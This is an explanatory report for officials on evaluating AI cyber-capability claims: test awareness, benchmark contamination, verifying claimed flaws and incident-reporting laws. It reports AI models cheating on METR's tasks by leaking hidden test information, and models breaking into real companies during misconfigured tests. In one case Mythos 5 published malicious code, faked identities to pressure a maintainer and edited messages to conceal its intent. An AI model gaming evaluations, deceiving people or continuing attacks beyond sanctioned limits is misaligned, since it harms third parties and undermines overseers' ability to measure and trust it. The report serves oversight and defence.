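In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from ordinary use, and asked which were which. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Given one test and one ordinary conversation, it would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time. The human comparison group scored 0.92.

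Those models were answering a direct question, but models also remark on tests without prompting. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in about 13% of its conversations with an automated tester. That is a minimum for how often it noticed a test, since a model can respond to signs of one without writing about them. Both figures are for older models. METR gave no rate for the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, but saw "substantial situational awareness and reasoning about the evaluation environment".

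A model's ability to recognise a test matters most when the test is meant to show how the model will behave. OpenAI built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task to see whether it will attack something outside the permitted target. Sol, without the safeguards on the public product, did so 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. Astra may be better behaved, but a model that had learned to recognise this kind of test could also score 0%. So could a model that misbehaves in one case in a hundred, if the test had few runs. Before relying on the figure, an official should ask how many runs it covers and whether anyone searched Astra's reasoning for remarks about being tested.

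XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree on whether newer Anthropic models behaved better because of their training or because they noticed the evaluation. Repeating the same test cannot settle this. Testers would have to change how realistic the situation looks while keeping the task the same, and see whether the behaviour changes.

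A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. It could do this because of its training, because someone told it to, or because a high score would bring restrictions. Bad elicitation can also produce a low score, so the score alone is not evidence of sandbagging. It is more suspicious when a model solves hard programming problems but fails easy security tasks that need the same knowledge. Ordinary refusal training can cause that pattern too, so testers should rule it out first.

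Sol cheated and hid its mistakes fairly openly, and OpenAI caught it, so METR thought OpenAI would probably have noticed worse tendencies as well. METR says it could become more worried if a future model misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. The reasoning is sound, but it means no test result a developer could produce would reassure everyone. Like Apollo, METR proposes giving outsiders deep access to the company's internal systems.

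### When the model already has the answer

A model trained on much of the internet may have been trained on the test itself. Google DeepMind (2026) calls this benchmark contamination and announced a pilot in August to prevent it. The company, Singapore's AI safety institute and three other organisations are testing a Gemini Flash Lite model on confidential tasks inside a cryptographically protected system, so that the company cannot use the tasks to improve later models. The method could suit a government that wants to keep its tasks secret and a developer that wants to keep its weights secret. But the pilot covers only one of Google's smaller models, and answering questions inside a sealed system is much simpler than attacking a simulated network for 15 hours. An agency with little time can get some of the same protection by writing a few new tasks and comparing scores on the new and old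 tasks.

A model can also find the answer during the test, which is why METR produced three estimates for Sol. METR measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes a set of more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. In one task, Sol hid code in its trial submissions that revealed information about the secret tests METR would use to mark its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same harness.

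METR normally counts cheating as failure, which put Sol's time horizon at about 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting the cheating as success raised the estimate above 270 hours, far beyond what the tasks can measure. Leaving out the cheating runs gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.

None of the three methods is clearly right. Counting the runs as failures may be too harsh, since a model that took a shortcut might have been able to do the work honestly. Counting them as successes is too generous, because copying an answer is easier than solving the problem. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. METR considered none of the figures robust. It based its judgment that Sol was not far ahead of existing models partly on the general trend and partly on scores that OpenAI had supplied.

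A government should ask whether its decision would change between the lowest and highest estimates. If officials would restrict the model at 270 hours but not at 11, they don't yet have a usable result. The testers should then close the loopholes and repeat the affected tasks, telling the model plainly what is off limits, because METR thinks the wording of the instructions affects how often models cheat.

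Cheating is harder to define in a hacking test, where finding a route that nobody intended is part of the skill. A model that steals the answer from a badly protected scoring program has shown that it can exploit a weakness, but not that it can get through the network the testers built. The report should record those two findings separately. A fault in the network can also give the model part of the solution, as the router error did in Zero Energy.

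### Break-ins during misconfigured tests

After OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, other developers searched their own test records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a Claude model had got into a real organisation's systems. The six runs involved three organisations, and the earliest dated from April. In every case the model's instructions said it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the testing company Irregular had left the connection open.

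In four of the runs, Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the fictional target company and attacked the same real company instead. Irregular had given the fictional company a name that matched the real one's website. The model extracted passwords and other credentials, and got into a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs, it eventually recognised in its reasoning that the system was real, but it carried on.

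In the second incident, Mythos 5 found setup instructions for a made-up company that told employees to install a software package that did not exist. The model created an account on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages, and published a malicious package under that name. The package stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real computers ran it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware, and Mythos 5 used credentials from that machine to get further into the company's systems. Early in the run, it had written in its reasoning that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026.

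A model that mistakes real use for a test may do things it would otherwise refuse to do, so testers cannot assume that test awareness always makes a model more careful.

In the third incident, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real. Anthropic sees a possible improvement from older to newer models, but rightly warns against concluding much from three uncontrolled cases.

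Google's models did something similar in May. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Gemini guessed the password of a real company with the same name as Irregular's fictional one. In two other tests, it found credentials for real companies in public code repositories and used them. Google says the model stopped each time it worked out that the company was real.

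Meta confirmed its own case in August. Fortune (2026) reported that Irregular had accidentally given a Meta model internet access and that the model exploited a security flaw. An unnamed source quoted in Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* said that Muse Spark 1.1 also changed the victim's internal systems. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) distinguishes these configuration errors from the Hugging Face attack, in which an OpenAI agent found a previously unknown flaw and used it to reach the internet.

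Irregular later said that its customers' disclosures traced to the same issue in one evaluation scenario, according to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, but Anthropic describes three different fictional scenarios. Both accounts could be true if Irregular used "scenario" to mean some shared part of its set-up, but the difference matters to any customer trying to work out whether the fault affected its own tests.

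METR (2026) said on 31 August that an initial scan of its evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. But METR had itself been attacked. In March attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and used up a substantial amount of credits, and in May others probed METR's systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. A tester with access to a model whose safeguards are turned off would be a more valuable target.

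### AISI's test on the live internet

AISI gave its agents internet access deliberately, not through a configuration mistake of this kind, so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. Its incident happened in late July, during a 122-run comparison of two cyber ranges. AISI's *Incident Report* records 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of those runs.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run. Nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (about 21%) included at least one such action, compared with one of Sol's 35 (about 3%). These rates are poor estimates of how often either model would misbehave elsewhere. The runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages and reusable accounts that later agents found and used. Most of the actions were also part of one long effort by a single agent.

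In that effort, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When somebody publicly questioned the change, the agent edited its earlier messages to make them look harmless. It also sent files to people directly. The maintainer refused the code, and a suspicious member of the public opened it only in a sealed environment. AISI found no resulting harm, but it acknowledged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

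The agent's actions began on 25 July, and AISI noticed them on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. Nobody had built monitoring to watch the agents as they worked. AISI also hadn't told the agents to stay away from real people, and in some runs a faulty prompt led them to conclude that they could solve the task only by going beyond its limits.

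Better instructions would probably have helped, but AISI's later experiments suggest that testers should not rely on them. The Indian Express article *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* describes how researchers gave Mythos 5 a summary of its actions and repeatedly edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person unconnected to the test. The model attacked about as often as before. It sometimes agreed that the attack would do harm and then went ahead, or wrongly concluded that the target was simulated. Because the edits changed the facts the model had rather than forbidding it to attack, the experiment doesn't show that a clear prohibition would fail. But the result is bad enough that testers should not make a prohibition the only barrier.

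The incident also led AISI to pause its riskiest hacking tests. On 1 October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its work after tightening internet controls, adding live monitoring and changing how it designs tests. An unsafe test can therefore prevent a government from checking new alarming claims for weeks.

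### What to settle before the first run

Testers should put isolation ahead of realism. Most of what an agent needs from the internet is software and documentation, which testers can copy onto a server inside the sealed network. Some testers want more realism. Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) quotes Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, who argues that measuring a model properly means getting as close as possible to the real threat. He has suggested controlled access to realistic online environments, including the internet. He has a point, since an attacker would have the internet. If a test needs a live connection, testers should block everything except a short list of addresses and check those addresses for places where an agent could post messages or upload code.

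Before starting the model, testers should try to reach the internet themselves from every machine in the test. A supplier's written assurance is not enough, because Anthropic and Irregular each misunderstood the same set-up. Testers should also check that no fictional company in the test shares a name with a real one. AISI's guidance adds that containment should not depend on the model choosing to stay inside.

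Somebody has to watch the runs as they happen. Software can flag new accounts, attempts to contact people and connections to unexpected addresses, and it should be able to cut the connection without waiting for a person. A fifteen-hour run will continue overnight, so the agency needs a duty officer throughout.

That officer needs written authority to stop every run at once, including runs on a contractor's or developer's machines, without first asking a minister or the company. The order should also require that the logs be kept. Somebody outside the test team should have to approve any restart, because the team will be under pressure to finish before a release date.

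Affected organisations need quick notice because they may not know about the incident. Anthropic identified its three incidents on a Friday and contacted the victims the following Monday. The two it could reach had not noticed the break-ins. Irregular told Google about the Gemini cases at the end of July, at least two months after they happened. Google made sure that the three companies knew. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that it also notified the authorities. Google told the public only after The Wall Street Journal reported the story in September, and explained that the model had done no damage.

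A government tester should set a deadline, perhaps 24 hours, for a first warning to anyone whose systems a model may have entered. The warning should include the times, addresses and accounts involved so that the recipient can search its own records. A public report can wait until those affected have fixed the vulnerabilities, but the tester should publish one even if nobody suffered a loss, because other testers may have the same fault in their tests.

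An evaluator needs records to tell customers promptly that a test was faulty. SC Media's commentary recommends that contracts give customers the right to learn, months later, whether their tests ran on a faulty configuration. The evaluator therefore has to record which version and settings each run used, who approved them and what changed. An agency should ask for this record for every run, and for notice of any similar fault the supplier finds while working for another customer.

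Liability is the least settled question. Computer-misuse law may decide whether anyone committed a crime, but a small company with a damaged database also needs to know who will pay to repair it. Anthropic said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", which is a good attitude for an engineer but not a promise to pay. The agency, developer and supplier should agree in writing who investigates, who compensates victims and who carries the insurance. When a government orders the test, the simplest arrangement is for it to pay victims promptly and recover the money later from whoever was at fault. Otherwise a volunteer who maintains free software might have to sue a ministry, a developer and a contractor to find out which was responsible.

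### A checklist for somebody else's report

Most officials will read test reports that other people wrote. These questions should expose the common problems:

1. Which version of the model did the testers use, and which safeguards were on?
2. Who paid for the test, and who could change or block the report? OpenAI had the legal right to stop METR from publishing conclusions about Sol's risks that depended on confidential information. METR said the review had not changed its conclusions, but told readers not to treat the work as formal oversight.
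3. What harness, reasoning setting and token budget did the testers use, and was the score still rising when the budget ran out?
4. Did the other models in the comparison run under the same conditions?
5. How many attempts did the testers make, how many did they discard, and why?
6. How did they count cheating, and would the conclusion survive if they had counted it differently?
7. Could the model have seen the tasks in training or looked up the answers during the test?
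8. Did a person read the records of the successes, and did the model's reasoning mention a test?
9. Does the conclusion go beyond the environment, for example from an undefended simulation to real banks?
10. Did the testers check whether the model reached anything outside the test, and can they show the network logs?

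## Checking a claim without access to the model

Sometimes officials have no test report because the developer has refused access, works in another country or has only just announced its claim. They can still inspect what the model is said to have produced, download the model if its weights are public, or challenge the developer to solve tasks that nobody outside the agency has seen. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic said Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, many of them in software whose code is public, so outsiders had plenty to inspect.

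### Tracing one flaw

One of Anthropic's main examples was a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system common on servers. FreeBSD's maintainers published an advisory on 26 March, twelve days before the announcement. The public catalogue of software flaws lists it as CVE-2026-4747, and anyone can compare the code before and after the patch.

The old code copied data from the network into a space with 96 bytes left, without checking the data's length. The data could be up to 400 bytes long, so an attacker could overwrite up to 304 bytes of neighbouring memory. An engineer can confirm this by sending oversized data to an unpatched copy on an isolated machine and watching what happens.

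A catalogue number for a software flaw is fairly weak evidence on its own, because it shows only that someone authorized to assign numbers accepted a report. A patch is stronger evidence, since maintainers seldom rewrite code to fix a flaw they don't believe is real.

Software maintainers can also provide evidence that a claim is overstated. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw in curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model did better than earlier tools.

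### How many findings have been confirmed

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of the flaws its models have found in open-source software. These were the totals on 2 November 2026.

| Stage | Findings | Who vouches for them |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | Only the models |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 | – |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 | Six firms that Anthropic engaged |
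| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | Anthropic |
| Acknowledged | 3,635 | Maintainers, though a reply is not agreement |
| Patched | 629 | Maintainers |

The number of confirmed findings is therefore 6,009 if one trusts the firms Anthropic chose, or 629 if not. The lower figure is an undercount because repairs take time. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, maintainers had patched 97 of 1,596 reported flaws (6%) by May, and the share was 12% by November. Both counts cover all Claude models, so Mythos Preview's own total is unknown.

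In April, Schneier's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* criticised Anthropic for not disclosing how often the model was wrong. The dashboard partly addresses this criticism by showing that the firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed. But that rate may not hold for the other 31,590 candidates, because Anthropic sends the most serious-looking ones for review first. The firms also count a flaw as real even if somebody had already reported it or the maintainers are unlikely to fix it.

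Anthropic's claim was about flaws of high or critical severity. The dashboard compares the model's severity rating with an outside firm's for 1,868 findings, and the two agree 88% of the time, close to the 89% that Carlini and colleagues reported in April for 198 findings. But of the 302 flaws that the models rated critical, the firms agreed on only 170, or 56%, and rated nearly all the rest high.

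Altogether, the firms rated 1,411 of these flaws high or critical. About 4,100 other confirmed findings have no published rating, and the total would pass 2,000 if 600 of them are serious. The claim of "thousands" is probably right, but the published ratings do not yet prove it.

In April, Anthropic said contractors would check every report before it went out. By November it had sent 3,225 reports, 63% of the total, to maintainers without that check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings. An official should not treat those reports as confirmed until a maintainer accepts them.

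### Hashes published in advance

Anthropic could not describe unpatched flaws without helping attackers, so it published hashes of its reports on them. A hash is a short string that a formula computes from a file. Any change to the file changes the string, and nobody can practically work back from the string to the file. Once a flaw is fixed, Anthropic publishes the report, and anyone can run the formula on it and check that the result matches the hash published earlier.

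Anthropic promised to publish the files behind the hashes in its April post within 135 days of reporting each flaw. It has since built a ledger of 7,349 hashes. A matching hash proves that the developer had that exact file when it published the hash, but not that the flaw in the file is real. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the hashed files "could be empty". Until a file is public, an official should give its hash almost no weight.

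The ledger's dates come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day a hash first appeared on the page. An agency that may want to rely on a hash later should save its own dated copy of the ledger.

A dishonest developer could also publish hashes of a thousand guesses and reveal only the ones that turned out well. Anthropic's ledger makes this harder because withdrawn entries stay visible, so outsiders can count the entries the company never revealed.

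### Why a real flaw does not prove autonomy

Carlini and colleagues wrote that Mythos Preview found almost all of its flaws without human help after an initial prompt. Outsiders cannot verify this from the public record. According to AISLE, a security company, FreeBSD's advisories credit "Nicholas Carlini using Claude, Anthropic". That credit would be accurate whether Carlini wrote only the initial prompt or spent a week steering the model towards the right function.

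A reported flaw also doesn't show how many other attempts failed. Anthropic's search of OpenBSD, another operating system, took about a thousand runs and cost just under $20,000. The run that found the best-known flaw, which was 27 years old, cost less than $50. The search also found several dozen other things, but someone who saw only the successful run would badly underestimate the cost of finding such a flaw.

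The number of findings is indirect evidence of automation, because a small team could hardly have found thousands of flaws by hand in a few weeks. To check how much people helped find a particular flaw, an official would need the prompt, the full transcript and a count of the failed runs, which only the developer has.

The claim that Mythos Preview can write exploits is even harder to check. Carlini and colleagues report that it turned known Firefox flaws into working exploits 181 times, while Opus 4.6 did so twice in several hundred attempts. They ran this test themselves, without the browser's sandbox, which normally confines an attack. Outsiders can run an exploit once it is public, but they cannot calculate the model's success rate from it.

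Epoch AI tried to get around this by combining about fifteen hacking benchmarks, some with developer-reported scores. It estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in writing exploits, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. It was less sure about the model's lead in finding flaws, although the public record is most detailed there. In May, 21 large organisations recorded serious flaws at a rate 262% above their 2025 level, but Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use, so the rise may partly reflect people searching more.

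### Finding the same flaws with weaker models

Several groups have looked for the same flaws with publicly available models, but gave them very different amounts of help. Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* showed eight small models the exact function that contained each flaw. Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* started from the right file, had the model divide it into pieces, and sent a separate agent to each piece. David and Gervais's *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) also supplied the right file but had each agent search all of it. *System Over Model, Tested*, by the pseudonymous clearbluejar, ran AISLE's scanning software on a folder of about 50 files.

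| Test | Help given | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort | The exact function and some context | 8 of 8 models | 1 of 8 models explained it fully |
| Vidoc Security | The file, searched piece by piece | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, 3 of 3 runs each | Opus 4.6, 3 of 3; GPT-5.4, 0 of 3 |
| David and Gervais | The file | GPT-5.5, 3 of 3; a Claude model, 1 of 3; Kimi K2, 0 of 3 | 0 of 9 runs |
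| clearbluejar | A folder of about 50 files | Neither of two models reported it at first; both usually found it in repeat runs | Not tried |

Fort's result attracted the most attention, but his test was the least like a real search. His models also tended to report flaws that were not there. When he gave six of them the repaired FreeBSD function, three reported a flaw in all three runs, and only one was correct every time. Fort works for AISLE, which sells a rival system, though he published his transcripts and said he had not tested a full search.

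False alarms were the main problem for clearbluejar too. The first scan produced 30 findings, of which one was a real defect, and it was not the FreeBSD flaw. An extra filtering step cut the list to five. The filter also kept the FreeBSD flaw when clearbluejar fed it in, but clearbluejar built the filter knowing which flaw it had to keep, and a real searcher would not know that. AISLE's later post, *System Over Model*, claims that its scanner can find real flaws across a whole codebase without being told where to look.

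David and Gervais ran 54 attempts on six flaws and found the right one six times. They allowed only 250,000 input tokens and 15 minutes per stage, so a longer search might have done better. The paper also appears to contain a mistake. It calls one model Claude Opus 4.7 but gives the identifier claude-opus-4-20250514, which belongs to a model from May 2025. If the identifier is right, the single success listed for "Opus 4.7" isn't evidence of what Opus 4.7 can do.

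Vidoc Security, which also sells security software, did better on OpenBSD partly because its method guaranteed that some agent would look closely at the right function. It did not report how many false alarms the other agents raised, and it did not try to reproduce the full FreeBSD exploit.

These tests are good evidence that weaker models can recognise some of the flaws Mythos Preview found once somebody has narrowed the search. They are much weaker evidence that the models would have found the flaws unprompted, because every tester knew that a flaw existed and roughly where. A matched comparison would start Mythos Preview and a weaker model on the same large codebase and count the false alarms, but a government without access to Mythos Preview can test only the weaker model.

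### Downloading the model

According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the Chinese company Z.ai announced in August 2026 that it would hold back the weights of its new model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Once a model's weights are public, officials can test it without the developer's help.

CAISI did this in April with another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. It ran the model on cloud computers with the developer's recommended settings, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that the set-up worked. It committed in advance to nine benchmarks, so it could not pick the ones that made the model look weak. The benchmarks covered hacking, software, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning, and CAISI kept some of the tasks private.

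DeepSeek's own figures put DeepSeek V4 Pro level with American models released about two months earlier, while CAISI's put it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. On 285 difficult capture-the-flag tasks, CAISI scored V4 Pro at 32%, Opus 4.6 at 46% and GPT-5.5 at 71%.

CAISI combined the benchmarks by estimating an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task. The chance that a model solves a task is then 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). On the scale CAISI published, each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek 800, so the 460-point gap multiplies the odds by 3^2.3, or about 12.5. GPT-5.5 should therefore solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek has an even chance of solving.

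The eight-month figure is a poor measure of hacking ability because hacking makes up only a fifth of the overall score. AISI, which looked at hacking alone, put the best open models four to seven months behind. For DeepSeek's 32%, CAISI ran only some of the tasks and used its statistical model to estimate the results for the rest.

The token budget may also have been too low. CAISI allowed one million tokens, weighted by type, while AISI has allowed 50 million on its harder short tasks. A million output tokens from DeepSeek cost $3.48, so an attacker could easily afford more. *Code-Augur* (2026) describes a harness that used the same DeepSeek model to find a flaw in the encryption library wolfSSL that Mythos had reported first. The search took 2.25 hours and cost $1.39. This is only one case, but it is a reason not to treat a model that scores 32% as harmless.

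CAISI is also part of the Commerce Department, which promotes American industry, so a foreign reader might suspect it of underrating Chinese models. Other governments can download the same weights and check the result, though not on CAISI's private tasks.

In July, AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. They reported their results after Moonshot released the model on 16 July and before the 27th, when it planned to publish the weights. They used ExploitBench, in which a model tries to exploit 41 real flaws in a browser component and gets credit for each stage it reaches. ThreatCluster's *Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed* (2026) gives Kimi K3's score as 32.2%, compared with 24.4% for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and 76.2% for the leading American models. According to The Decoder, Kimi K3 never produced a complete exploit, while the American models did so on 20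 of the 41 tasks.

Kimi K3 did better on AISI's 32-step company network, where it reached step 17 on average. TechInformed reported that GLM-5.2 averaged step 11 and the leading American models 28.5. The agencies concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended companies if somebody gave it a way in. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found much the same pattern on different tasks, with Kimi K3 clearly better than GLM-5.2 but unable to solve anything in the harder set.

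Downloaded weights do not show who is using the model, whether the company has a stronger unreleased model, or how well the filters on its online service work. A test that finishes after the weights are released can help defenders prepare, but it cannot stop the release. CAISI published its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) 22 days after that model came out.

### Challenges on unseen tasks

A public challenge tests all entrants on tasks the organisers have kept secret. The best-known example is the AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, ran from 2023 to 2025. The organisers planted flaws in copies of real open-source programs. Each team's system had to find the flaws, supply an input that triggered each one, and write a patch that did not break the program. The rules barred human help during the scored rounds. In the August 2025 final, seven systems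 together found 54 planted flaws and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted.

The ban on human help makes such a contest better evidence of autonomy than a list of confirmed flaws. But planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, and a team could combine several models with its own software, so the result doesn't show which model was responsible. The contest also didn't test whether the systems could break into a network. It took two years, which is far too long for checking an announcement.

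An agency could run a much smaller version in days. It might plant 20 flaws in a large program, publish a hash of the answer key, and give the developer 24 hours to find the flaws. The hash would let the developer check afterwards that nobody had changed the answers. The agency could run public models on the same code for comparison.

The developer's experts might help the model, and the agency could not rule this out without an observer in the room. A large program and a short deadline would limit how much the experts could help. A good result would therefore be strong evidence that the developer has a system that finds flaws quickly, but weaker evidence that the system works alone. A bad result would mean less, because a developer that wanted to avoid restrictions could hold back some of the answers.

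## Incident reports and investigations after the event

After an AI system breaks into a real organisation, officials can use records of what happened as well as test results. The victim, its cloud provider and the developer may each hold such records. But governments often hear about such cases late. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the Australian government did not learn of it until September.

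### What an incident can prove

A successful break-in shows that an attack worked against a real system with whatever defences it had. AISI's Zero Energy result could not show this, because nobody was defending the network. An incident can also reveal behaviour that nobody thought to test for. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were instructed to exploit one flaw in different software. The attack is therefore evidence of what the models do without being asked, as well as of what they can do.

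It is much harder to tell how reliable the attacker was. A victim sees the attempt that succeeded but usually knows nothing about attempts on other organisations, and nobody can count undetected attacks. An agent that breaks into one company could have a success rate of one in two or one in ten thousand.

The victim's logs also rarely show how much a human was directing the attack. They record commands and their source addresses. A very fast series of commands rules out a person typing each one, but an ordinary script could also have issued them. Even if a model clearly issued the commands, a person may have chosen the target, supplied a password or restarted the model when it got stuck. To find out, investigators need the prompts, which only the attacker or the developer is likely to have.

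An AI agent can breach an important target without unusual abilities. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called the Medicare breach "not super-sophisticated", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. If he is right, the breach is evidence about the agent's behaviour and the portal's security, but it does not show that the model could do something older models could not.

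### What the reporting laws require

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Most of these incidents involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Even if no one is harmed, developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, unless this happens in a test designed to bring out such behaviour.

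New York's RAISE Act uses much the same definition but sets a shorter deadline. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, specifies that deadline in days.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
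| Who reports | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Such developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
| What counts | Stolen weights or loss of control that leads to death or injury; catastrophic harm; dangerous deception of the developer | Much the same | Death or serious harm to health; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment |
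| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 2 to 15 days, and 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Who sees the report | Office of Emergency Services, which may share it with other officials | An office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, for developers with revenue above $500 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

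Because these definitions mostly depend on harm, a developer may not have to report a near miss, even one that reveals a lot about what its model can do. The developer is also the first to judge whether an event qualifies. California lets members of the public report incidents too, so a victim could submit its own account if it knew that an AI system was responsible.

### Would the rules have warned Australia?

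According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the breach occurred on 19 June, OpenAI discovered it on 12 August, and the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September. The prime minister's office learned of it nine days after that email. Khaleej Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian AI probe* (2026) reports that OpenAI says the breach was unintentional and compromised no private information. Its agents did see some non-public data on Australian government websites.

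Australia therefore learned of the breach 83 days after the access. OpenAI did not know about the breach for the first 54 days, and for the other 29 it knew but had not told the agency. All the reporting deadlines start when the developer discovers the incident, so none could have shortened the 54 days.

If SB 53 had applied to the breach, OpenAI would have had to report it by 27 August, two weeks before it wrote to Services Australia. But on the public facts the breach probably doesn't qualify, because nobody was hurt and there is no sign that the agent deceived OpenAI in a way that raised the risk of catastrophe. The RAISE Act's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 15 August, but the Act was not in force, and the breach probably wouldn't have met its definition of an incident either.

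The EU code's five-day limit for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach would have expired on 17 August. It is debatable whether the breach was serious enough to count. The Commission also reads the Act as requiring an effect on the EU market, which a break-in at an Australian portal would not obviously have.

Even a prompt report would have gone to authorities in California, New York or the EU, and none of the three laws requires the developer to tell the victim. Ordinary data-breach laws generally put the duty to notify on the organisation that holds the data, but Services Australia, which held it in this case, did not know there had been a breach. Kwon agreed with a suggestion that the agency might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email.

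Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had wanted to understand more facts before contacting those affected, and that it had learned to inform them even with partial information. Australia is considering a mandatory reporting regime, which OpenAI says it would welcome. A duty to warn the victim within 72 hours of a reasonable suspicion would have brought the notice forward to about 15 August. OpenAI could have given notice earlier than that only if it had monitored its agents better in June.

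The warning also has to reach somebody who can act on it. Services Australia's *Report a cyber security system risk* page lets members of the public report weaknesses, but it doesn't take reports of cyber-attacks and sends people to the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, for those. A foreign developer could easily write to the wrong inbox. A reporting law could prevent this by naming one national contact that is staffed day and night.

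### Anthropic's espionage report, November 2025

Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to run a spying campaign. The group claimed to Claude to be a cybersecurity firm doing defensive testing. *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, reports that the campaign tried to get into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation independently.

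Anthropic said people chose the targets and made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. Its head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, told The Wall Street Journal that they stepped in to tell Claude to continue or stop, or to ask whether it was sure about a result.

The percentage of work credited to the model depends heavily on what is counted. If a campaign takes 1,000 commands and five human decisions, the model did more than 99% of the work by number of actions, but it might have done much less if the measure is which decisions determined the outcome. Asking the model "are you sure?" also matters a good deal when it makes things up. Anthropic acknowledged that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work. Only a few of the attempted intrusions succeeded.

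The report described the stages of the attack and the kinds of tools involved, but it didn't include indicators of compromise, such as internet addresses and file hashes, that other organisations can search for in their own logs. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher, was among those who complained about the omission. Dan Tentler, who runs a security firm, doubted that attackers could get models to cooperate so much better than everyone else could.

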